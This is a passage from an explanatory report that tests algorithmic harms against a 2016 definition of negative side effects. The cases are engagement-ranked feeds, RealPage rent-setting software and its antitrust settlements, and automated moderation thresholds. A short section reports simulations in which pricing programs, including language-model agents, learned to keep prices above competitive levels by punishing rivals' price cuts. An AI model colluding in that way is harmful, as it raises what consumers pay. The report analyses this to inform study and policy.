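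The documents are also incomplete, and Gizmodo, which published some of them, calls them an unfiltered but fragmented record. They support the claim that Facebook knew its ranking rewarded hostile and divisive posts. But the passages made public in these reports concern the tone of what people saw and published, and do not show that Facebook knew it was turning particular users into extremists.

What YouTube knew is easier to infer from its actions. In 2019, it announced that it would reduce the spread of videos that came close to breaking its rules, so it must have accepted by early that year at the latest that its recommendations were spreading them. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of these videos had fallen by half, but Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked this against people's behaviour. YouTube also maintained that most views of such videos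 came from other sites that linked to it, which is roughly in line with the half that Chen and colleagues found.

Courts have considered a narrower question about what platforms knew. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by Islamic State in Istanbul claimed that Twitter, Google and Facebook had helped the group. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The justices treated the recommendation software as indifferent to the kind of content it matched with users. They held that the companies did not become accomplices by failing to remove terrorists they knew in general to be using their services. They sent the Gonzalez family's case against Google back to a lower court for reconsideration in light of this ruling. The court decided only whether the allegations were legally sufficient, so the ruling did not establish what any engineer knew. Still, software that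 is indifferent to what it recommends resembles the robot and its vase. YouTube's 2026 settlement over harm to minors, which the OECD monitor records, concerned features meant to hold young users' attention and is not a finding of fact.

### How far the case fits the 2016 definition

Somebody did specify an objective. This is certain for Facebook and Twitter, whose weights are public in part, and a reasonable inference for YouTube.

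The objective also appears to omit what users come to believe. The terms described in leaked and published accounts cover only what users do, including their complaints. This omission has been less clear-cut at YouTube since 2019, because a rule that holds back borderline videos in effect adds a penalty for this particular side effect, giving the company's ranking at least some sensitivity to extremism.

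Ranking for engagement exposed Twitter users to more anger and hostility in a study by Milli and colleagues, which changed only the ranking and kept the users and the accounts they followed the same. Experiments have found no lasting radicalization on average, but they had little power to detect it in the few people most at risk. If engagement ranking did radicalize some users, present evidence suggests this was a by-product rather than a way of increasing engagement, because the models in which a feed increases engagement by changing its users' preferences are still simulations that assume such changes. Proposals to penalize these changes, like the one in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), are therefore precautions against a mechanism that researchers have not yet observed on a platform.

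Mosseri's announcement is consistent with Facebook wanting friendlier conversations and choosing a poor measure of them, which Amodei and colleagues would call an accident. But from late 2018, Facebook received warnings from outside and soon from its own researchers, and its chief executive weighed the fixes against engagement. The weights that remained after that are harder to call an accident because keeping them was a decision, whatever the company would ideally have preferred.

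The baseline is the hardest condition to meet for the people whose stories started the debate. Researchers can compare today's ranking with a newest-first feed or with a user's own viewing. But Cain watched his videos before the 2019 changes, on a version of YouTube that outsiders can no longer run, so nobody can use a bot to simulate what he might otherwise have watched.

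## Rent-setting software and higher rents

Higher rents are easier to measure than radicalization, because rents are recorded in dollars and the records go back to before most landlords bought the software. It is less clear that higher rents are a side effect, since landlords buy the software to collect more rent.

### From lease records to a recommended rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords three "revenue management" products that calculate what rent to charge for a flat: YieldStar, its newer version AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage acquired from its main competitor in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that landlords use them for about 4.2 million American flats, roughly a tenth of all rentals in metropolitan areas and about 30 percent of those in buildings with 20 or more units.

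The exact formula is not public. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which government lawyers filed to explain a settlement with RealPage, describes many of the parts. Together with RealPage's own documents and interviews with former staff, it gives roughly these steps:

1. The software collects records. YieldStar and AIRM draw on the programs that landlords use to run their buildings, which hold applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Competing landlords' records go into the same pool, including the rents tenants really pay, which can differ from the advertised ones. LRO relies on what a landlord types in, which has sometimes included private information about rivals.
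2. Statistical models make forecasts. One of AIRM's models predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a given building. Two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew.
3. The software estimates the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the number of tenants changes when the rent changes by 1 percent.
4. It calculates a rent. Managers can adjust some settings, such as how full they want the building to be. Special rules called "guardrails" can override the result, and the Justice Department says these tend to push rival landlords' rents above the competitive level.
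5. The manager accepts the rent or reviews it.

Suppose a block has 100 flats, two of them empty, and 20 leases are about to end. The renewal model gives each of those 20 tenants a 40 percent chance of staying, so the landlord can expect 12 to leave, which makes 14 flats to fill. Forty people are looking for a flat, and the demand model predicts that 30 percent of them will apply at a rent of $1,500 and 20 percent at $1,600. The block would then have 98 occupied flats at the lower rent or 94 at the higher one.

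RealPage emphasizes that managers may follow, change or ignore the recommendation. Former employees told the investigative newsroom ProPublica, whose 2022 article on YieldStar preceded the lawsuits, that landlords adopted as many as 90 percent of the recommendations. One former executive said staff typically pushed back on 10 to 20 percent. The government's complaint alleges that RealPage urged customers to accept recommendations automatically, and that a manager who rejected one had to give a business reason for each floor plan. Managers are a weak check on the software because they work for the landlord, and the tenant pays if they accept a bad recommendation.

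### A block of 100 flats

Suppose every tenant in a block of 100 flats pays the same rent. At $1,500 and 98 percent occupancy, the block earns $147,000 a month. At $1,600 and 94 percent, it earns $150,400, so a program that maximizes revenue would choose the higher rent. The 94 remaining tenants pay $9,400 more in total, which exceeds the $6,000 lost on the four additional vacant flats.

By the test used earlier for feeds, the higher rent is a means to the higher score, because the block would earn only $141,000 if the 94 tenants went back to paying $1,500. The empty flats are a by-product of the rent increase, as the broken vase was a by-product of the short route. The landlord gains nothing from them, since revenue would rise to $156,800 if four more households moved in at $1,600.

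An empty flat reduces revenue by $1,600, but that figure leaves out what the flat was worth to the people who would have lived there and what it cost them to move. Those losses are the closest match to the vase, because nobody has the use of an empty flat, whereas the extra $9,400 goes to the landlord.

According to ProPublica, Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, said on a 2017 earnings call that a company managing more than 40,000 units had aimed for 97 or 98 percent occupancy. With RealPage's software, he said, it ran at 95 percent while revenue rose by 3 to 4 percent. Winn's company sold the software, and his figures don't separate its effect from rent changes that would have happened anyway.

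Camden Property Trust, an early customer of YieldStar, reported that its tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, after it adopted the software, while its revenue grew by 7.4 percent. Its chief executive, Ric Campo, told a trade publication that driving revenue and pushing people out had netted $10 million. He later told ProPublica that the remark sounded awful and didn't reflect how he saw renters.

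Suppose a second landlord owns an identical block across the street, and each has 94 tenants paying $1,600. If the first raises his rent to $1,700, he keeps 86 tenants and earns $146,200, which is $4,200 less than before. A program that maximizes only his revenue would keep the rent at $1,600. But if five of the eight departing tenants move across the street, they bring the second landlord $8,000. A program that maximizes the two blocks' combined revenue would raise the first landlord's rent, because the two landlords together would earn $3,800 more.

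Rent-setting software can produce what economists call joint profit maximization without any instruction to raise rents. Its formula only has to use the elasticity of demand faced by all its customers together instead of the elasticity faced by a single building. Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear which elasticity RealPage uses.

### Rents in the recession and the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim tried to infer the answer from rents. They collected data on yearly rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted the software and when. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used it, including some run by each of the 20 largest management companies.

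The software could affect rents by helping landlords react faster to the market or by pricing its customers' flats jointly. The two explanations lead to different predictions about how buildings with the software will compare with similar buildings without it.

| Explanation | Rent | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster reaction, in a recession | Lower | Higher |
| Faster reaction, in a recovery | Higher | Lower |
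| Joint pricing, at any time | Higher | Lower |

Buildings with the software charged less and filled more flats during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged more and had more vacancies during the recovery of 2014 to 2016. Companies that buy such software may differ from those that don't, so Calder-Wang and Kim also predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where its manager operated, and found the same pattern. The recession result is strong evidence that the software helped landlords react faster to the market, since joint pricing would have raised rents. The recovery result fits both explanations.

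They then compared neighbourhoods and found higher rents and lower occupancy where more buildings used the same program. If the software only helped landlords react faster, rents and occupancy in the buildings using it should have risen or fallen together as more of the neighbourhood adopted it. Strong demand is an unlikely explanation because it would have raised both rents and occupancy. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could still explain the pattern.

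To account for costs, they estimated renters' demand in ten cities and calculated two markups for each building, one assuming its owner sets prices alone and one assuming all users of the same program price as a single firm. Subtracting a markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. If the pricing model is right, that cost should not vary with things that affect only how much competition the building faces.

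For 2009 to 2017, this test favoured joint pricing among users of the same program. The score was 2.93 for RealPage users and 2.67 for LRO users, where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the score for full coordination among all users was 1.48, which is too low to be conclusive.

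If LRO's users priced jointly, as the test suggests, pooled private records can't be the only cause. Donald Davidoff, LRO's main developer, told ProPublica that he had used public market data partly to avoid concerns about collusion, and the Justice Department acknowledges in its complaint that LRO doesn't need the same type and quantity of rivals' private data as YieldStar. Landlords may have entered enough private information to matter, or the two programs may share some other feature. The test might also be detecting something else that users of the same program have in common, although Calder-Wang and Kim got the same result when they allowed for shared management companies.

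Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $13.60 a month to the markup on each flat in 2009 and $24.90 in 2019. The added markup would be $53.10 if RealPage could eventually price all its customers' flats jointly. The 2019 figure is a little under 2 percent of the average rent in their data. Across 4.2 million flats, it comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, although they report a yearly total of $1.5 billion.

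Calder-Wang and Kim also estimate that a 1 percent rise in one building's rent typically loses it 3.26 percent of its tenants. At that rate, the $100 increase in the 100-flat example would drive out about 21 tenants, not four, and revenue would fall. The example, like Winn's story, requires tenants who are much less sensitive to price. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, landlords maximize profit, so a rent increase can raise profit even when revenue falls, if the emptier building costs less to run.

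### The White House estimate

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, published in December 2024 by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, gives a larger figure. It estimates that coordinated pricing cost renters in buildings that use the software $70 a month, about 4 percent of their rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023.

The Council of Economic Advisers' method is much simpler than Calder-Wang and Kim's. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two elasticities from an earlier draft of their paper, −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all buildings together, and assumes that the elasticity moves in a straight line from the first to the second as the software's market share rises. If the share is a quarter, the group of users faces an elasticity of about −4.08. In the simplest pricing model, a seller's markup as a share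 of price is 1 divided by the elasticity, ignoring the minus sign, so the markup is 24.5 percent of rent for the group and 20.9 percent for a building on its own. The gap, 3.7 percentage points before rounding, is close to the Council's average, which it based on separate calculations for each metropolitan area.

The Council assumed that landlords who use the software coordinate, citing Calder-Wang and Kim for support, so its $70 estimate is not independent evidence of coordination. The newer draft replaces both elasticities, with −3.26 and −1.30. On the same rough arithmetic, these figures would raise the gap to about 5.4 percent of rent. Because the estimate changes this much when its inputs are revised, its order of magnitude is more trustworthy than the exact dollar figure, and the Council itself recommends reading it that way.

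Both estimates leave out renters in buildings without the software, whose landlords can charge more when competitors do. These renters never dealt with RealPage or its customers, so their loss looks more like an externality than the loss to those customers' own tenants. But it isn't purely a by-product, because buildings that use the software would lose more tenants and earn less if other landlords kept their rents down.

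### Objections to the estimates

RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The results for the recession years support his claim for that period. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the software's users in Seattle charged less in 2009 than they would have without it, because few landlords had it and the effect of quick reactions outweighed that of joint pricing. By 2019 both effects were pushing Seattle's rents up. Campo blames the general rise in rents on a shortage of housing, which is compatible with these findings, since an extra $25 a month can't account for rents that nearly doubled in some cities in the decade before the pandemic.

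*Why Algorithmic Pricing Rather Benefits Consumers* (2024), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, argues that even where the software is most popular, landlords use it for at most 35 percent of rented multifamily properties, so the rest would undercut any attempt to raise rents together. This is a good argument against a citywide monopoly but a weaker one against a modest markup, because a group of landlords can profit from raising rents as long as some of the tenants who leave one member's building move to another's. Adoption is also uneven. When Calder-Wang and Kim divided each metropolitan area into four groups by rent, they found that in 29 of the 200 groups, more than half the buildings used the software in 2019.

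PYMNTS reports an objection, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, that a building has a fixed number of flats, so a nearly full one can't take many of the tenants who leave its rival, and coordinating gains the pair less. In the two-block example, suppose the second block already has 98 tenants. It can take only two of the departing households, which brings in $3,200 against the first landlord's loss of $4,200, so the joint increase no longer pays unless the second landlord also raises his rent. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offer this as an explanation of why Calder-Wang and Kim's number is small.

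Shared information might also raise rents without any coordination. A landlord who learns that nearby flats are renting for more than he thought may raise his own rent without considering other landlords' income. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that pooled data can change prices even when each landlord maximizes his own profit, and they set out a model to separate this effect from the effect of coordination.

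There is reasonable evidence that the software raised rents in good years by a small percentage, and that part of the increase came from pricing that served its users as a group. The evidence on how this happened is much weaker. Calder-Wang and Kim could not inspect the programs, and they say their findings can't settle whether anyone broke the law.

### The lawsuits

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, and the courts combined the cases in Tennessee. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, describes a fund of $359,925,000 for people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and according to the website, the court has not decided who is right.

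The court has since approved the settlements as fair, according to a filing of October 15, 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The approval dismisses the case only against the defendants who settled. Ten days before that filing, renters asked a Tennessee federal court to let them pursue price-fixing claims over RealPage's software as a class (Monterose, 2026, *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit*).

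The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in North Carolina in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that landlords unlawfully agreed to share private data through RealPage and to use software that aligned their prices, and that RealPage monopolized the market for such software. The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices, and quoted them as saying that a rising tide lifts all ships. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord told RealPage it had raised rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software.

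RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that it includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. RealPage agreed to follow these terms while the court considered them:

- When the software calculates a rent, it may not use private data from competing buildings, with narrow exceptions.
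- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- The existing models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage may not impede a landlord who wants to reject a recommendation. Each landlord must set his own conditions for automatic acceptance, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
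- RealPage must stop surveying competitors' rents for the software and stop discussing pricing strategies or private market data at its meetings with landlords.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

The terms restrict what data the software uses and how strongly it pushes customers to accept its recommendations. As the Justice Department describes them, they don't specify which elasticity RealPage must use. A program trained on old data could still recommend the rent that is best for its customers as a group if its formula assumed that tenants had nowhere else to go. The monitor might catch this, but a better guess would require seeing the formula.

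The settlement did not end the states' claims. On October 1, 2026, Perlman (2026) reported in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* that the North Carolina court had refused to dismiss them, which lets the case continue but isn't a finding that the accusations are true. The District of Columbia has its own suit against RealPage and several landlords, and Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 29, 2027 trial date.

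McQuade (2025), in *Apartment Pricing in the Era of AI, Algorithms, and Big Data*, argues that RealPage fits poorly into existing antitrust law and that legislators should target the use of private data in shared pricing programs. According to the government, the landlords didn't share records directly with one another, but each sent them to RealPage, which used them to recommend rents to all. Antitrust law therefore has the same difficulty as the 2016 definition, which is establishing what the people who bought and built the system agreed to or wanted.

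### Prices that programs learn to keep high

Pricing programs might also raise prices without a shared supplier, pooled data or a human plan. For example, two petrol stations might each use their own program that learns by trial and reward. Each station makes $100 a day if both charge a high price and $70 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it makes $120 and the other makes $40.

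A program that considers only today's profit will cut its price. But suppose the rival's program has learned to respond to a cut with three days of low prices. Cutting the price then earns $120 on the first day and $70 on each of the next three, or $330 in total, while keeping it high for all four days earns $400. Each program may learn through trial and error that high prices earn more, even though it maximizes only its own station's profit.

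In simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a while, then gradually returning to the high price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the simple learning programs with agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Prices in their simulated markets also settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high they went.

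Field evidence is much scarcer. Calder-Wang and Kim knew of only one earlier empirical study of the question, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), on German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. After adoption, prices rose where two stations competed but not where a station had no local rival.

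That comparison is informative because a station without rivals has nobody to coordinate with, so if the software raised prices just by setting them more skilfully, it should have raised them at those stations too. But the study is indirect, since it relies on inferences about who used the software and what the software learned. Other economists, including Kühn and Tadelis, argue that practical constraints may limit such collusion outside simulations.

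### Which conditions the pricing cases meet

The 2016 paper's conditions give different answers for the three kinds of harm.

| Condition | Higher rents from shared software | Tenants priced out and flats left empty | High prices learned by separate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody specified an objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The objective leaves out what was harmed | No | Mostly | No |
| The system did harm by pursuing the objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
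| The designer did not want the harm | Unlikely | Doubtful | Plausible |
| There is a baseline | Estimated | Estimated | Exact only in simulations |

Revenue rises by a dollar for every extra dollar the tenant pays, whereas the robot's reward did not depend on the vase. Higher rents therefore fail the second condition, even though the objective arguably leaves out the tenant's budget. Higher prices learned by separate programs fail it for the same reason, since the station gains what the motorist loses. The harm is a means of raising revenue, even if nobody at either station planned it.

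It is hardest to tell whether the designer wanted the part of the rent increase that came from joint pricing. RealPage advertised that YieldStar could help landlords beat the market by 3 to 7 percent, so it plainly wanted higher revenue for each customer. Whether it also wanted customers to price as a group depends on how the joint pricing arose, and Calder-Wang and Kim suggest several possibilities.

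If engineers wrote joint maximization into the formula, the harm was intended. That would match the "Intentional" label on the RealPage entry in the AI Incident Database, though the label rests mainly on the accusers' account. The programs might instead have learned to coordinate, as in the simulations. Or the software may have estimated demand incorrectly. When a city booms, rents and the number of people looking for flats rise together, so a naive analysis would underestimate how strongly rent increases deter tenants. A program with this error would recommend rents that were too high in every building that used it.

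That last possibility would be an accident, but not a negative side effect in the 2016 sense. The program would have learned something wrong, and better data or statistics would correct it without changing the objective. The mistake would also cost the landlord money if his competitors didn't make it too.

Tenants' forced departures are the best candidate for a side effect, because landlords gained from the higher rent and not from the departures themselves. Yet Winn presented lower occupancy to investors as a profitable discovery, and Campo counted the people who left as part of a successful strategy. Landlords could also have told the software to keep their buildings fuller. They are like the designer who foresees that the vase will break and decides that saving it isn't worth the detour.

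For all of these harms, the conclusion can depend on the baseline. Landlords who used the software lowered rents in the recession compared with landlords who set them by hand, so by that comparison there may be no harm to classify for those years. The Council of Economic Advisers instead compared coordinated rents with the rents that equally well-equipped landlords would set independently. By construction, its estimate includes the cost of coordination but none of the benefit of faster pricing.

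## Automated moderation and wrongful removals

Deleting an innocent post does not advance a moderation program's objective, whereas the higher rent that hurts a tenant does advance a pricing program's. Designers normally count such deletions as errors. Platforms still delete millions of innocent posts, partly because violations are rare and partly because many companies consider missing a violation worse than deleting an innocent post.

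### From a score to an appeal

Automated moderation usually works in four steps:

1. A classifier, a model trained on posts that human reviewers have labelled, gives each new post a score. If the model is well calibrated, 30 percent of the posts that score 0.3 really do break the rule.
2. Software compares the score with a threshold that the company has chosen.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the software acts. It may delete the post, hold it for a human reviewer, or suspend the account.
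4. The user can appeal, and a reviewer or another program looks again.

Some systems look for copies of known illegal images instead of scoring new ones. They also use a threshold for how close a match must be.

Human reviewers often check a classifier's flags before a platform acts on them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers find no violation in millions of the videos that software flags each quarter. A classifier can therefore make many mistakes without harming anyone, as long as someone checks its flags first.

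A false positive is an innocent post that the system treats as a violation. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removes. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent posts that it removes. When violations are rare, a system can have a low false-positive rate without high precision, though people easily confuse the two.

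### A billion posts

Suppose users publish a billion posts and 0.1 percent of them break a rule. Suppose the moderation system has 95 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Innocent posts | 4,995,000 | 994,005,000 | 999,000,000 |

The system correctly leaves up 99.5 percent of innocent posts, yet about five of every six posts it removes are innocent. Of the 5,945,000 posts it removes, 950,000 break the rules, a precision of about 16 percent. To reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, it could remove no more than about one in every 9,500 innocent posts.

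If 10 percent of the posts were violations, the same classifier would have a precision of about 95 percent. On real platforms, violations can be as rare as in the first example. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

One precision figure for a whole platform can therefore hide low precision on less common violations. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts each quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If Facebook removed 300 million spam posts with 92 percent precision and 8 million violence and incitement posts with 50 percent precision, its overall precision would be 91 percent. For this reason, Meta counts false positives separately for each type of violation.

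### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a company considers a missed violation nine times as bad as a wrongful removal. If a post has a probability p of breaking a rule, the expected harm is 9p from leaving it up and 1 − p from removing it. Removal does less expected harm when 9p > 1 − p, so the best policy is to remove any post with more than a 10 percent chance of breaking a rule.

Suppose a company assigns a penalty of 9 to each bad post it leaves up and 1 to each innocent post it removes. If 100 posts each have a 12 percent chance of being bad, the expected penalty is 88 for removing them all and 9 × 12 = 108 for leaving them up. By its own standards, the company does better if it deletes 88 innocent posts to catch 12 bad ones. If the chance were 8 percent, the penalties would be 92 for removal and 72 for leaving the posts up, so they would stay.

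With these weights, even the 16 percent system is worth running. The violations it catches would have had a total weight of 8.55 million, compared with about 5 million for its wrongful removals. If the company thought missed violations and wrongful removals were equally bad, it would do better with no moderation than with this system, and it should remove only posts with more than a 50 percent chance of violating. If it thought wrongful removals were nine times as bad, the threshold would be 90 percent.

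Better classifiers reduce the number of hard choices, but someone still has to make the ones that remain. Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022) quotes the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who writes that moderation will always involve error and that one pertinent question is "which kinds of errors should be preferred".

### Ignored and lightly weighted harms

The objective in the moderation example has a term for wrongful removals, with a weight of 1 against 9, whereas the robot's objective in the vase example had no term for the vase.

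A small penalty can have the same effect as none. Suppose the robot's designer subtracts one point for a broken vase. The straight route now earns 39 points, which is still more than the 38 for going around, so the robot still breaks the vase. The penalty has to exceed two points to change the robot's route in that room.

But if the detour took only half a second, the robot with the one-point penalty would go around, while the original robot would still break the vase. Making a harm easy to avoid shows whether an objective gives it little weight or none. A moderation system that gave wrongful removals no weight would delete every post with any chance of violating the rules, because that is the surest way to catch every violation. The nine-to-one rule leaves up posts with an 8 percent chance of violating, and no large platform deletes everything. Wrongful removals are therefore usually part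 of the objective, so they are not negative side effects under the 2016 definition, which covers aspects of the world that the objective ignores.

The other 2016 test is whether the harm would remain with perfect learning, and here the answer is less clear. More data would fix some mistakes, but some posts are ambiguous however much data the classifier has seen. The same photograph of a flag may be propaganda or part of a history lesson, and the difference may depend on something the software can't see. If 12 percent of such posts are propaganda, a perfect classifier scores them all at 0.12, and the nine-to-one rule deletes them all. The weights cause that harm, so if they are wrong, the objective function is wrong, even though it omits nothing.

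An error term normally counts each wrongly deleted post as one mistake, whether the post was a picture of someone's lunch or an advertisement their business depended on. The objective therefore includes the mistake but may leave out its consequences for the poster. This is the best argument for calling some wrongful removals side effects, and it applies mostly to suspended accounts, where the consequences vary the most.

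### Who sets the weights

Laws can also encourage platforms to remove too much. A 2017 German law threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove illegal posts, but set no fine for removing too many. A company that follows these incentives will set a low threshold for removal, even if it has no view on whether wrongly removing a post is worse than wrongly leaving one up. The European Union's later Digital Services Act pushes somewhat the other way by requiring platforms to give reasons for removals and handle complaints.

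Public pressure also affects the weights, and its direction can change. Fortune (2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg blamed traditional media for presenting misinformation as a threat to democracy after Donald Trump's first victory, and said Meta had tried in good faith to address the concern. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that he called the recent elections a catalyst when he loosened the rules in January 2025. The two elections pushed Meta's rules in opposite directions, for reasons that had little to do with the accuracy of the software.

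The weights can also differ between users. Meta's cross-check program gives listed users extra protection from wrongful removal. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended separating users whose speech matters for human rights from those who are a business priority. Meta agreed to do this "wherever possible". In the earlier arithmetic, if a wrongful removal counts 1 for an ordinary user and 27 for a celebrity, the software should delete the ordinary user's post at a 10 percent chance of violating and the celebrity's only at 75 percent. A company that can set such weights has considered the harm of wrongful removal and decided to count it more for some users than for others.

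Wrongful removals resemble an externality because the company chooses the removal threshold and the user bears most of the harm. A company that gives these errors little weight is still not indifferent to them.

### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic, so its software could pass fewer doubtful videos to a person. YouTube wrote that it could limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, or cast a wider net "with the knowledge" that some innocent videos would also be removed. It chose the wider net and let the software remove more videos without human review. For violent extremism and child safety, it "accepted a lower level of accuracy", and removals in those areas more than tripled.

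Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the totals:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

These figures give only a loose range for the number of wrongful removals. At least 161,000 removals, or 1.4 percent, were wrong. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 5.6 million. The actual number is probably well below that, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. Many owners may also not have cared, because 42 percent of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

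In May 2020, YouTube's software took down the live stream of the Women of Sex Tech conference and banned the organizers, though the event broke no rules, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Content moderation systems*.

YouTube put extra staff on appeals and decided not to issue strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident of the violation. Both measures reduce the harm from each mistake, which suggests that YouTube gave that harm some weight. In September, according to Tubefilter (2020), YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more reviewers because machines were less precise.

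Facebook also sent reviewers home, and its removals of child sexual abuse content fell by almost half and of suicide-related content by 79 percent, according to a Protocol report relayed by Tubefilter. Some of this drop may be due to a lack of staff. Still, two companies with similar problems made opposite errors, so the technology alone did not determine which error would grow.

### Meta's change of threshold

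In 2025, Meta raised the confidence threshold its filters must meet before removing anything. Late the previous year, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, had written that "our error rates are too high", in a blog post quoted in a news report that Northeastern University carries. In January, Zuckerberg announced that the threshold would be much higher and that filters would look only for illegal and severe violations. For lesser ones, Meta would wait until somebody reported a post. In the transcript that Tech Policy Press published, he calls this "a trade-off" in which Meta would catch "less bad stuff" and take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

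| Period | What Meta reported about mistakes |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | One or two of every 10 removals may have been wrong, not counting large spam attacks |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by about half from the previous quarter |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75 percent since the effort began |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram |
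| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Mistake rate steady, but false positives briefly more than doubled because of a bug |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram |

The December estimate, repeated in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), implies a precision of 80 to 90 percent. The later figures are only slightly better, yet Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a sharp fall in US mistakes. Both can be true because a company that removes less content makes fewer wrongful removals, even at the same precision. Social Media Today raises this objection and notes that Meta's detection of bullying dropped by 20 percent. The December estimate also left out spam attacks, and the later precision figures may cover a different mix of posts.

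Meta still makes many moderation errors, although its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. That percentage is small mainly because people post hundreds of billions of items. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together about 570,000 a day.

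Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company gets these figures. Its staff label samples of removed posts as violating or not. Sometimes a second person also labels a post, and a third breaks ties. The metric therefore measures how often removals follow Meta's rules, as judged by people working for Meta, and does not count violations that Meta's software missed.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's quarterly spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent by mid-2026, though Meta attributes the rise to world events. Harmful posts that a filter leaves up can reach a wider audience through the feed's ranking.

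### Accounts suspended over child-safety rules

In the summer of 2025, users of Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp began reporting that Meta had locked them out after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025), a Los Angeles television report, describes a children's intensive-care nurse called Natalia, whom Meta accused on July 2. She lost 15 years of photographs on Facebook. Her email address was connected to her boyfriend's business account, so his contracting firm also lost its page, on a day when about five customers were in touch with him. Another woman, Marty Macias, lost the WhatsApp account she used to talk to her family in Mexico. Both women appealed without success. Several people who paid Meta about $15 a month for a subscription that includes support told the station that the subscription had not helped them.

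Nobody outside Meta knows which part of the system failed. The users suspected AI, and Karen North, a communications professor at the University of Southern California, blamed overreliance on it. According to the OECD summary of similar cases, Meta admitted some errors, denied a widespread problem and reversed some bans after journalists asked about them. The reversals suggest that the users who got their accounts back were innocent and that the ordinary appeals had not worked.

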